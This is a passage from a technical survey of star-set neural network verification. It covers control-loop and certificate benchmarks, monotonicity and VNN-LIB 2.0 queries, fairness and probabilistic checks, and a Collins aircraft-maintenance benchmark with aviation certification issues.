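| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | Not proved | – |
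| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 227.2 (smaller starting set) | Unknown | – | – |

All four tools proved the cruise-control requirement with the same friction coefficient that Tran and colleagues used in 2020. This is consistent with NNV's "unsafe" results because the 2026 scenario is easier. The lead vehicle brakes at 2 instead of 5 m/s² and starts at least 79 metres ahead. The different scenario and the newer hardware also make it unfair to compare the tools' speed with NNV's five minutes per case.

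The benchmarks that remain difficult involve many control steps or a complicated requirement. The pole-balancing controller takes 500 steps, one every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA succeeded only with the starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, or less than 3% of its original volume. In the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft behave well, but the reachable set that CORA computes grows uncontrollably. The requirement is a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. Its formula contains square roots, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinearity.

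How a controller is trained can matter as much as the choice of tool. For the navigation task, CORA's developers trained one controller in the standard way and a robust one on whole sets of states. To verify the standard controller, CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly and took about 180 times as long as for the robust one.

One benchmark tests whether a whole sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, which the ACAS Xu properties do not cover. It uses VerticalCAS, a related system that tells a pilot each second whether to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has nine small ReLU networks, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. The aircraft start about 130 feet apart in altitude and must be more than 100 feet apart after each of the next ten steps. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the requirement held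 for two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the worst permitted acceleration, it held for only one of the four. Each analysis took less than half a second.

These networks are all small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues point out that verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation, and suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant causes some of the remaining difficulties.

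### Checking one step instead of many

A different approach avoids following the loop at all. An engineer proposes a certificate, which is a function B that assigns a number to every state, and calls a state certified if B(x) ≤ 0. The system is safe for all time if it meets three conditions:

- every starting state is certified
- every certified state satisfies the safety requirement
- every certified state leads to another certified state after one step.

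The certified states then form an invariant. For cruise control, they would have to include all starting positions and speeds and exclude every state in which the distance is too short.

The third condition involves two states, x and the next state x′, but an ordinary network verifier can still check it. The engineer builds one large network that takes x, computes the controller's command, applies the equations of motion to get x′, and outputs both B(x) and B(x′). The verifier then looks for an input with B(x) ≤ 0 and B(x′) > 0. If there is none, the condition holds. The computation required does not depend on how long the system runs.

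The cersyve benchmark at the 2026 verification competition consists of such merged networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each property combines the second and third conditions. Ladner and colleagues note that the input set is the entire bounded state space, whereas most other benchmarks cover a small region around a data point. Such a large input set makes star-set verification harder, even on networks with only a few thousand parameters.

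LSNC-ReLU concerns stability, meaning that a simulated quadrotor returns to its target state. The certificate of stability is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and which falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Each property covers a ring of states where V lies between two given values.

The one-variable system shows why such proofs can be difficult. Its next state is 0.5x, so V(x) = |x| is a suitable Lyapunov function, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The verifier must show that V(x′) − V(x) is never positive for x between −1 and 1. The difference is −0.5|x|, which is zero at the target, but an approximate star gives an upper bound of 0.5 and so cannot prove the condition. Exact mode proves it with one split, at x = 0. Checking only a ring that leaves out the target also helps. If |x| is at least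 0.5, V falls by at least 0.25, which leaves some room for approximation errors.

Star-set tools have had little success with LSNC-ReLU so far. NNV solved nine of the 80 instances, and n2v solved none. The time limit averaged less than 30 seconds per instance, which may have been too short for a slow exact analysis. NNV and n2v also entered cersyve, where α,β-CROWN had the top score or tied for it. nnenum entered neither benchmark.

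### Who supplies the certificate

The verifier checks a certificate but does not find one. For LSNC-ReLU, the α,β-CROWN team trained the controller and the Lyapunov function. The full cersyve package includes tools for training certificates, and some of these tools use the verifier's counterexamples to correct the certificates. The competition includes both certificates with only the initial training and versions with further tuning.

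An engineer using this method therefore has to train a certificate as well as a controller, then merge both with the equations of motion. As with any invariant, a failed check does not prove the system unsafe, because another certificate might still work.

Control theory can sometimes supply the certificate without training. In the one-variable system, any command between 0 and 2x keeps |x′| ≤ |x| when x is positive. Given a proof of this, the verifier only has to check that the network's command always lies in that range, which is a linear condition on its input and output. For cruise control, the corresponding rule would set a minimum braking force for each combination of speed and distance.

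The proof also depends on the model of the physical system. LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that ReLU is the only nonlinear function in the merged network. A proof about this approximation applies to the original equations only if the certificate also accounts for the approximation error. Cruise control has a similar problem because its friction term contains v², which a merged ReLU network could only approximate.

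The 2026 competition also had a benchmark called nonlinear adaptive cruise control, with one network and 50 properties. Its proposers had not yet supplied a description when Ladner and colleagues listed it, so it is unclear whether the properties concern a certificate, a single command or something else. The benchmark exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which introduced nonlinear operations, so its properties probably include a nonlinear condition on speed or distance. A star-set tool would have to approximate such a condition because its final check accepts only linear inequalities. α,β-CROWN scored highest on this benchmark.

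## Monotonicity: properties that a single input-output query cannot state

A star-set verifier finishes by checking whether the output set overlaps an unsafe set, made up of one or more regions bounded by linear inequalities. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the unsafe set has nine regions, and in each one a different wrong digit scores at least as high as the right digit. Every requirement the verifier can check this way has the form "for every input x that meets a condition P, the output f(x) meets a condition Q."

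A network is monotone if a larger input never gives a smaller output, so x′ ≥ x implies f(x′) ≥ f(x). A network that estimates how many rows a database search will return, for example, should not lower its estimate when the search covers a wider range. An estimate of 500 rows cannot break this rule by itself, only in comparison with another estimate, such as a higher one for a narrower search. Monotonicity is therefore a relational property, which compares two or more runs, and a query about a single input and its output cannot state it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) discusses two other relational properties: global robustness, which concerns any pair of nearby inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one image, and global equivalence, which compares two networks on every input.

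### Two runs in one star

The function f(x) = 2x is monotone. Let x be between 0 and 1, and let x′ = x + d with d between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that computes the two output sets separately gets [0, 2] for f(x) and [0, 3] for f(x′). Both sets are exact, but they do not show which outputs belong together. They allow f(x) = 2 with f(x′) = 0, so the verifier can only bound the difference f(x′) − f(x) between −2 and 3, which does not prove that f is monotone.

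A single star can hold both runs. Its predicate variables are x and d, and its two coordinates are x and x + d. The network maps these to 2x and 2x + 2d. Subtracting one from the other gives

f(x′) − f(x) = 2d ≥ 0,

which proves monotonicity. The x terms cancel because both runs use the same predicate variable.

With ReLU neurons the cancellation is less reliable. ReLU itself is monotone, but approximate mode cannot prove this for x between −1 and 1. At x = 0, the triangle for the first run allows an output of 0.5 and the triangle for the second allows 0, so the lower bound on the difference is −0.5. Exact mode proves the property by splitting the star into three pieces. Approximate mode could also prove it by adding the inequality ReLU(z′) ≥ ReLU(z), which holds if z′ ≥ z over the whole star and is linear in the predicate variables. In deeper layers z′ − z can often take either sign, so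 the extra inequality becomes weaker.

Star sets can also establish monotonicity for small ReLU networks from a single run in exact mode, although this can take a lot of computation. Each output star gives the affine function that the network computes on its piece of the input set. For y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the coefficient of x₁ is nonnegative on all four pieces, so y never falls as x₁ rises. The coefficient of x₂ is 1 on one piece and −1 on another, so y is not monotone in x₂.

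### Limits of VNN-LIB 1.0

The file format was a separate obstacle, because VNN-LIB 1.0 named only the inputs X₀, X₁, … and the outputs Y₀, Y₁, … of a single run, so a query could not compare two runs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the format also could not name values inside the network or state whether a verifier should use exact or floating-point arithmetic. Files could be very long, too. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose robustness property takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

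Version 1.0 had no formal grammar either, so different tools accepted different variants. This may explain why experts disagree about what it allowed. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the features it lacked, whereas Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

Engineers worked around these limits by changing the network. To check monotonicity, they can build a larger network that takes x and d, runs one copy of the original on x and another on x + d, and outputs the difference. The requirement is then that this single output is never negative, which any verifier can read. Roy and colleagues object that engineers do not deploy the merged network, and that a verifier that does not identify the two halves as copies cannot reuse bounds from one for the other.

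The competition's NN4Sys benchmark, on which star-set tools did poorly, includes both monotonicity properties and ordinary limits on prediction error, and the published scores do not separate the two.

The proposers of LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, faced a different problem. They had approximated a controller by a set of linear models and wanted to prove that the network stays close to them. Their requirement is

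Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U,

where L and U are the permitted errors. The limits on the output depend on the input, so the proposers added a skip connection that carries the inputs to the output layer. Another linear layer then computes the expressions they needed.

A star-set verifier does not need this change, because the predicate variables already link each output to its input. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, must stay within 0.25 of the linear model 0.5x + 0.25. The output set [0, 1] alone does not show whether it does, since an output of 1 is allowed at x = 1 but not at x = −1. A single approximate star proves the requirement. The upper side of its triangle gives f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which is the upper limit. The other two sides give f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x) ≥ x, and averaging them gives the lower limit, 0.5x. Star-set tools also did well on the benchmark.

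The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf needed a larger addition to its networks. These networks predict how to run a grid at the lowest cost, and each property limits how far a prediction may violate a physical constraint, such as the maximum flow on a power line. Some of these constraints contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express, so the proposers built the formulas into the network as extra layers. The properties could then be written in VNN-LIB, but the verifier had to handle functions that a star can only approximate. NNV proved 16 of the 69 properties and n2v proved 13, compared with 17 for SuperSimple, the minimal baseline tool, and 62 for α,β-CROWN.

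| Requirement | Workaround in version 1.0 | Can a star represent it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two runs of a ReLU network | Merge two copies | Yes, with splitting |
| Compare the output with a linear function of the input | Skip connection | Yes |
| Limit a quantity that contains sines or products | Extra layers that compute it | No |

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

The developers announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. Roy and colleagues set out its theory in May 2026. A file now begins by declaring one or more networks, each with its own named inputs and outputs. Apart from the line with the version number, the monotonicity query for the example above looks like this:

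```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input Z real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= Z[0] X[0]) (<= Z[0] (+ X[0] 0.5))))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

The assertions describe a counterexample in which Z is at least as large as X, but its output W is smaller than Y. If no values satisfy all three assertions, the network is monotone on this range. The "equal-to" line declares that f and g are the same model, so the verifier can share bounds between them. The keyword "isomorphic-to" declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

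The two outputs are equal when Z = X, so a monotonicity proof has no margin at that point. A tiny rounding error in an LP can make the computed difference negative, so an engineer may have to allow a very small decrease.

Version 2.0 also lets a query refer to values in hidden layers. This suits star-set verifiers, which already compute a star for every layer. The type "real" lets a verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Star-set tools make this assumption, so real-valued queries describe their guarantees more accurately than queries that specify 32-bit numbers.

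The arithmetic is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so ml4acopf still needs its extra layers for sines and cosines. Users have also proposed support for derivatives and a standard proof format, but version 2.0 has neither.

The most basic limit is that a query can only check whether some input satisfies the assertions. This is enough to check a property of every input, because the verifier can search for a counterexample, but a query cannot express a property that mixes the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", such as "for every disturbance x there is a correction u that brings the output to zero".

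Suppose a network outputs x − u, where x is between 0 and 1, and the property is that every x has some correction u that makes the output zero. If u can be anything from 0 to 1, the property holds, because u = x always works. If u can only be between 0 and 0.5, it fails for x = 0.8. The reachable sets are [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1], and both contain zero, so checking whether the output can be zero does not distinguish the two cases. A counterexample would be an x for which every u fails, and VNN-LIB cannot express "every u" inside a query. With only three possible corrections, an engineer could declare three copies of the network and require all of them to fail, but a continuous range would need infinitely many copies.

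### Results on the new queries

The 2026 competition included four benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, each with 50 instances and about 100 seconds per instance. Two of them use ACAS Xu networks, which should suit star sets. Each table entry gives the number of properties proved, then the number of violations found. A dash means that Ladner and colleagues report no result.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
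|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 47 | 0 / 50 | – |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 / 4 | 34 / 4 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 4 | – | – |
| Nonlinear cruise control | 34 / 16 | 32 / 17 | 32 / 17 | – | 18 / 1 | 23 / 16 |
| Multimodal network | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | – | – | – | – |

NNV's full score on monotonic ACAS Xu is weak evidence that star sets handle monotonicity well. All 50 properties are false, so the benchmark does not test whether any tool can prove that a network is monotone. NNV also runs the network on sampled inputs before it computes any stars, and those samples may have been enough to find every violation.

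Isomorphic ACAS Xu is a better test because most of its properties hold. Its proposers had not yet supplied a description, but the name suggests that each property compares two networks with the same structure. No dedicated star-set tool solved an instance. CORA, which uses zonotopes, proved 28 properties, so computing sets of outputs can work for this kind of comparison. Any zonotope can be written as a star, which suggests that the star-set tools lack software support or speed rather than a suitable representation. But exact mode would be slow because it has to split the input box along the boundaries of both networks.

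On the cruise-control benchmark, n2v solved 39 of the 50 instances, so star-set tools can already handle some of the new queries. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 violations, so at least one property must count as both proved and violated. This is probably because a competition rule gives full points for a counterexample within 0.0001 of the boundary but does not penalise a tool that proved the same property.

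### Fairness

Fairness requirements also compare two runs, since they concern whether two similar people get the same decision. NNV3 includes a method called FairNNV, which checks two kinds of fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, changes. Individual fairness requires the decision to stay the same even if the other attributes also change slightly.

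FairNNV turns this into an ordinary query by fixing one of the two runs. The fixed run uses one person's record, for which the network's decision is known. The verifier then only has to show that no permitted change to the record alters that decision, which is the same problem as local robustness. Engineers can treat monotonicity the same way when they start from a single recorded input, as in the aircraft-maintenance benchmark.

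Tumlin and colleagues tested FairNNV on Adult Census, a standard dataset for predicting income. The small network has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has a single hidden layer of 50. The table shows the percentage of people for whom NNV proved fairness and the average time per person.

| Change in other attributes | Small network | Seconds | Medium network | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
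| None (counterfactual) | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 | 82% | 10.10 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

Even when only the sensitive attribute changes, NNV could not prove fairness for 11% to 13% of people. The scores do not show how many of these are real violations. The steep fall in scores at larger changes is also hard to interpret, because a fair network should sometimes change its decision when a person's other attributes change. A person close to the decision boundary will fail the test even if the network ignores sex.

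Counterfactual fairness has the opposite problem. A network that ignores the sensitive attribute gets a perfect score, even if it relies on a closely linked attribute such as occupation. The proofs also cover only the people in the test sample. A guarantee for every possible person would again require two variable runs.

Group fairness compares rates, such as the share of men and the share of women whom a bank approves for a loan. An ordinary star shows which outputs are possible but not how often they occur. Tumlin and colleagues leave group fairness for future work.

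### Probabilities and time

StarV adds probabilities to star sets. Its probabilistic star, or ProbStar, assigns a normal distribution to the predicate variables and cuts it off at the edges of the input set. In exact mode, the inputs that lead to a violation form regions bounded by linear inequalities on these variables. StarV calculates the probability of each region and sums them.

Tran and colleagues applied this to ACAS Xu networks that violate their requirements. For property 3 on network 1-7, all 500 output stars were unsafe, so the network breaks the requirement on every input in the box. An ordinary verifier would report only that a violation exists. For property 2 on network 1-6, StarV found a violation probability of about 0.000009, using 376,352 output stars and 21 minutes. An approximate mode, which discards stars with a very low probability, took just under four minutes but only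 showed that the probability was at most 0.054.

But the precise figure for property 2 is doubtful. Tran and colleagues also ran the network on ten million random inputs. Only four violated the property, which gives an estimated probability of 0.0000004, but StarV's figure implies about 90 violations. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Either the two methods used different distributions, or numerical errors built up as StarV added the probabilities of 80,621 unsafe stars.

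StarV can also check requirements about time. It uses ProbStar temporal logic, which describes a sequence of reachable sets, one for each time step. The basic statements are linear inequalities on the state. Users can join them with "and", "or" and "not", and apply two temporal operators over a fixed range of steps:

- □[a, b] φ ("always") means that φ holds at every step from a to b.
- ◇[a, b] φ ("eventually") means that φ holds at one or more steps from a to b.

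A third operator, "until", follows from these two. For cruise control, the formula □[0, 50](gap ≥ required gap) expresses the safety requirement over 50 steps. An engineer could relax it to □[0, 40] ◇[0, 10](gap ≥ required gap), which allows the gap to fall below the required gap as long as it recovers within ten steps.

To see how a formula leads to a probability, take a system whose state x halves at every step, and the formula ◇[0, 2](x ≤ 0.2). The formula holds for a starting state x₀ when x₀ ≤ 0.2, 0.5x₀ ≤ 0.2 or 0.25x₀ ≤ 0.2. The last condition is the easiest to meet, so the formula holds exactly when x₀ ≤ 0.8. Suppose x₀ has a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, cut off at 0 and 1. The probability that x₀ lies between 0 and 0.8 is 0.927. Another 0.061 lies between 0.8 and 1, where the formula fails, and the remaining 0.012 lies outside the starting set.

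An "always" over many steps can take a lot of computation to verify if it contains an "or". If either of two conditions can satisfy the formula at each of 50 steps, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations to consider.

Tran and colleagues tested a temporal property of a learned cruise controller over 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps, and the satisfaction probability was 0.9512 each time. The missing 5% seems to be the part of the distribution outside the starting set, rather than a risk of failure. The cruise-control model has four uncertain starting values, and the probability that four independent normal variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means is also 0.9512. If this is right, every state in the starting set satisfies the property, which would also explain why the result does not change with the number of steps. An older method, which turns the formula into part of a neural network,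 also found that the property always holds. It took 357 seconds for 50 steps, while StarV took 29.

The temporal logic works only for a fixed number of steps. A version for ordinary stars without probabilities is still under development.

### Requirements without a formal statement

No file format can express the requirement that a car's camera system detects pedestrians, because nobody can define mathematically which images show a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as a general problem. A network should behave correctly on the inputs it will receive in use, but these are a small part of all possible inputs and usually have no precisely defined boundary. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise and have no right answer.

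The usual substitute is local robustness around labelled images. These proofs may not cover a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose, because that image may be far from all the labelled ones. Some competition benchmarks instead use a second network to generate the images, so that a few input numbers control the distance to a vehicle or the slant of a digit. This lets a proof cover larger and more meaningful changes, but only for images that the generator can produce.

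High-level specification languages address a related problem, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Engineers think in terms of distances, speeds and objects, while a verifier works with the network's numerical inputs and outputs. In the language Vehicle, an engineer can define terms such as "valid image" once and reuse them, attach a dataset, and state a requirement in the original units. The compiler translates the requirement into VNN-LIB queries. The CAISAR platform offers similar features and works with more verifiers.

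*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) explains why the translation is difficult. Suppose a requirement concerns two positive quantities a₀ and a₁, but the network takes their sum x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and their difference x₁ = a₀ − a₁. VNN-LIB allows only the network's own variables, so the compiler has to solve for a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2 and rewrite the requirement. For an image with hundreds of pixels, a general method for solving such equations would be slow. Vehicle's compiler uses the structure of the specification instead, and on representative examples its running time grows in proportion to the size of the input. It also removes unnecessary copies of a network, and in one example it reduced four copies to two by showing that some of their inputs were equal.

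A star-set verifier could avoid part of this work by using a₀ and a₁ as its predicate variables, since a star can represent their sum and difference directly. Translating the property into VNN-LIB loses this advantage. Daggitt and colleagues note that the translation cannot handle properties that alternate between "for every" and "there is", and that the compiler must be able to solve the equations linking the engineer's variables to the network's inputs.

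Vehicle can help engineers separate the problem of defining a pedestrian from the rest of the system, though it does not provide the definition. It can export a proved property of a network to Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, where engineers can combine it with a model of the car. They could then prove that the car stops in time whenever the camera system reports a pedestrian at a given distance. They would still have to assume explicitly that the camera system reports every pedestrian, and support that assumption by testing.

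## An aircraft-maintenance network: what industry can use

An airline can replace a part after a fixed number of hours or estimate how much longer that particular part will last. The second approach costs less if the estimates are good. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, trained neural networks to make such estimates for bearings and similar parts, and published the networks as a benchmark for verifiers. Star-set tools can now prove or disprove every property in this benchmark. The remaining obstacles to turning these results into evidence that an aviation regulator could accept have more to do with software engineering than with star sets.

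### The networks and their requirements

The networks estimate a part's remaining useful life, meaning the time until it needs replacing. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) supplies the trained networks, example properties and the procedures that generate the properties. The three networks are convolutional, with ReLU neurons and 400 to 800 inputs.

In *ModelStar*, Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use a network that takes hourly records as input. Some of the values are condition indicators that engineers extract from vibration sensors on the bearings. Others describe the flight, such as whether the aircraft is climbing and the load on the part, or the environment, such as desert. The version they used reads 40 hours at a time, with 20 values per hour. It has five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

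| Kind of property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | A small change in the readings changes the estimate only slightly |
| Monotonicity | A worse condition indicator never lengthens the estimated life |
| If-then | If the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in a given range |

All three properties suit a star-set verifier. The network outputs a single number, so the final check needs only one or two linear programs. Monotonicity normally compares two runs of the network, but here one run uses a recorded history whose estimate is already known.

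A maintenance engineer would want these requirements to hold for every possible history of a bearing. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replace each general requirement with many local ones, each about small changes to one history in the test data. They leave it to future work to derive a limit on what this substitution misses. Until then, a proof for one bearing's history does not guarantee anything about a bearing that wears differently.

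Each local property is first checked by set-based analysis. If the result is inconclusive, random simulation is used to search for a violation. If the simulation finds none, the property remains undecided.

### What the verifiers found

Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV's approximate mode on the benchmark's 62 instances and compared it with the interval bounds in MathWorks' commercial verification library.

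| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, approximate | 10 | 47 | 5 | 0.29 |
| MathWorks intervals | 10 | 47 | 5 | 0.65 |

NNV was about twice as fast, but its more precise sets proved no additional properties. The same interval bounds proved nothing on ACAS Xu, so the ten properties proved here must hold by a wide enough margin for a crude method to confirm them.

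The five unknown results reflect a limit of the approximate mode, since NNV, n2v, nnenum and α,β-CROWN all solved the full set of 62 at the 2026 competition. The old criticisms of star sets do not apply to this network, because the tools support its architecture, there is no loop, and the properties fit the standard format. But the benchmark gives an engineer no reason to prefer star sets, because the main rival solves it too.

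Three quarters of the answers in this benchmark are violations, which NNV can find by sampling inputs, without computing any stars. Much of the benchmark therefore measures how well a tool searches for counterexamples, which an ordinary testing program can also do.

### What 47 violations tell an engineer

The number of violations depends on how much change each property permits in the readings and in the estimate, so it does not mean that the network is wrong three quarters of the time. Kirov and Rollini intended the properties for assessing verification tools. Tumlin and colleagues do not break down the violations by kind of property, so the 47 could be mostly robustness failures or mostly monotonicity failures.

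They do show that good average accuracy does not guarantee sensible behaviour on nearby inputs. Ordinary training reduces the prediction error on recorded examples but does not force the estimate to fall when vibration rises. The direction of an error also matters, because an estimate that is too short wastes a usable bearing, while one that is too long could leave a worn bearing in the aircraft.

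Some violations may come from the wording of the property. Suppose an estimator reads the vibration level v₁ from an hour ago and the current level v₂, and computes the remaining hours as

R = 100 − 20v₂ − 15(v₂ − v₁).

The last term reasonably shortens the estimate when vibration is getting worse. Suppose the property to verify is that R never rises when vibration rises by up to 0.1. If both readings rise by the same amount d, R falls by 20d and the property holds, but it fails if each reading can rise separately, because raising v₁ alone by 0.1 increases R by 1.5 hours. That counterexample describes a bearing whose vibration has fallen over the past hour, though, so a longer estimate may be right.

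A star can represent two readings that change separately, using two predicate variables, or two that rise together, using one shared variable. Benchmarks usually list separate ranges, which cannot express the joint rise. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, Kirov and colleagues allowed for joint changes by defining some properties over changes to a whole trajectory.

An engineer has to look at each counterexample before deciding what to do. If no real bearing could produce it, the input set should be narrowed to exclude it. If the estimate moves the wrong way by a few minutes, a small tolerance may be enough. A realistic violation of several days calls for retraining, or for a rule that rejects the network's estimate in that region.

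It also helps to know how much of the input space violates a property. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a 2022 study by Vidot and colleagues that used mixed-integer programming to check monotonicity in a safety-critical avionics system. The study divided the input space into regions where monotonicity holds, fails everywhere or fails in part. Exact star-set verification can produce a similar map because it can construct the complete set of violating inputs, but with hundreds of varying inputs, the number of star sets may make this impractical.

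### The company's larger benchmark

Collins has also proposed a benchmark with 1.2 million inputs, about as many as there are colour values in a photograph of 640 by 640 pixels. If all 800 inputs of the maintenance network may change, its input star takes up about 5 MB. For 1.2 million inputs, the number of generators and the size of each both grow 1,500-fold, so the star would take up 11.5 TB, which is more than an ordinary computer could hold, let alone pass through a network.

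A star-set tool could still verify such a network against changes that can be described with a few numbers, such as a change in brightness or a small camera movement. It could not verify the usual robustness property, in which every pixel varies separately.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from Collins, Cofer (2023) calls perception the area where neural networks are strongest and also hardest to verify, because of both their size and their requirements. For example, the requirement to detect pedestrians has no exact mathematical statement.

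### What certification asks for

Aviation already accepts mathematical proof for conventional software. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, write that the software standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 allowed the use of formal methods from the 2010s. The standard emphasises sound methods, and it accepts a proof about source code as a proof about the compiled program only if the compilation is also certified.

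Aircraft manufacturers meet these demands with a chain of tools. Astrée, for example, proves that C programs of up to a few million lines contain no run-time errors such as invalid memory accesses. The CompCert compiler then comes with a mathematical proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. Each tool provides a guarantee that another relies on. Star-set verification has no such chain yet. Its results are about a mathematical function, and somebody still has to show that the program on the aircraft matches that function.

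Other parts of the conventional process do not carry over to neural networks at all. Engineers normally measure whether their tests exercise all the code. Cofer points out that a handful of inputs can reach full coverage of a neural network without revealing anything about unintended behaviour. The process also requires engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but no single weight in a network corresponds to one.

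A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a replacement process, known as AS6983 in 2023 and later as ARP6983 and ED-324. In Cofer's outline from May 2023, engineers had to provide evidence of three things about a trained network:

- Generalisation: it responds sensibly to inputs that lie between its training examples.
- Stability: small changes around a training example do not cause large changes in the output.
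- Robustness: it behaves acceptably near the edge of the conditions for which its designers intended it.

The terms can mislead, because what verification researchers call local robustness is closest to stability here. Local star-set proofs address stability directly. They support generalisation only as far as the verified regions cover the space between examples, and the Collins proofs cover regions around individual histories.

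The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the maintenance network with Collins. The summary of their April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of EASA's certification objectives. These objectives come from the agency's draft guidance for Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work alongside them. The report recommends no particular tool and says that scalability and applicability need further development.

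This is meaningful support from a regulator, but not an independent judgement. According to Cofer, Collins's aims for the project included getting EASA to validate formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance and establishing the company as a technology leader in the area. The estimates are also used for maintenance on the ground, where people have time to question them.

EASA carried the results into MLEAP, a two-year research project with Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA chose three test cases: transcribing air-traffic control speech, collision avoidance for drones with ACAS Xu, and inspecting aircraft from images. The final report, as EASA describes it, covers the representativeness of data and guarantees of generalisation as well as robustness. NASA (2024) set out evidence needed to assure machine-learnt components in aircraft,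 and a verifier could supply part of it. Unlike EASA, the US regulator, the FAA, prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general standards.

### Where proofs would matter most

Cofer proposes two ways to start using neural networks in aircraft before all the problems are solved.

| Starting point | Suitable networks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low criticality | Those whose failure has only minor effects | Tests against requirements, with a record of the data, architecture and operating conditions |
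| Low complexity | Those with a few well-defined sensor values as inputs, and no images | A full development process, plus a justification that no unintended behaviour exists |

The first route does not need formal proof. If an error in the maintenance estimate has only minor effects, Collins could in principle rely mostly on testing, and the star-set results would be a useful extra. That would change if the estimate were used to decide whether an aircraft may take off.

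The second route can lead to the highest level of criticality, and the justification can come from formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. ACAS Xu, with its five inputs, is a natural candidate. Cofer expects that engineers may be able to show that such systems have no unintended functions.

Star sets are therefore most useful for small networks whose errors could have serious consequences. Even then, if the network has very few inputs, an engineer can sometimes test the whole operating range at high resolution instead, or round each input to values that appear in the training data and check all of them.

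### Trusting the verifier

Engineers who use a tool to replace a check that a standard requires must show that the tool is fit for that use, a process called tool qualification. The requirements are generally lighter for a verifier than for a compiler, because a faulty verifier can miss an error but cannot introduce one into the aircraft.

NNV comes from a university group. Tumlin and colleagues automatically test every change to its code, including on established benchmarks, and none of the tool's answers were marked wrong at the 2026 competition. This is good practice for research software, but qualification would also need a precise statement of what the tool does and under which conditions, with evidence for each part. Qualification would have to cover the LP solver, the program that reads the network file, and MATLAB itself. The probabilistic mode would also have to be clearly separated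 from the sound ones, since both can report that a property holds.

Engineers would not have to trust most of this software if the verifier also produced a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. Linear programs suit this well. Suppose an output star has y = α₁ + α₂ with α₁ ≤ 1 and α₂ ≤ 1, and the unsafe region is y ≥ 3, or equivalently −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −3. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so the star and the unsafe region do not overlap.

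For larger problems, the solver can supply a multiplier for each inequality. The checker then only has to multiply the inequalities and add them, and it can use exact fractions. A complete certificate would also have to justify the bounds on every neuron, because an incorrect bound leads to an incorrect triangle. The certificate could become very long, but only the checker would need to be qualified.

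### Rounding on the real computer

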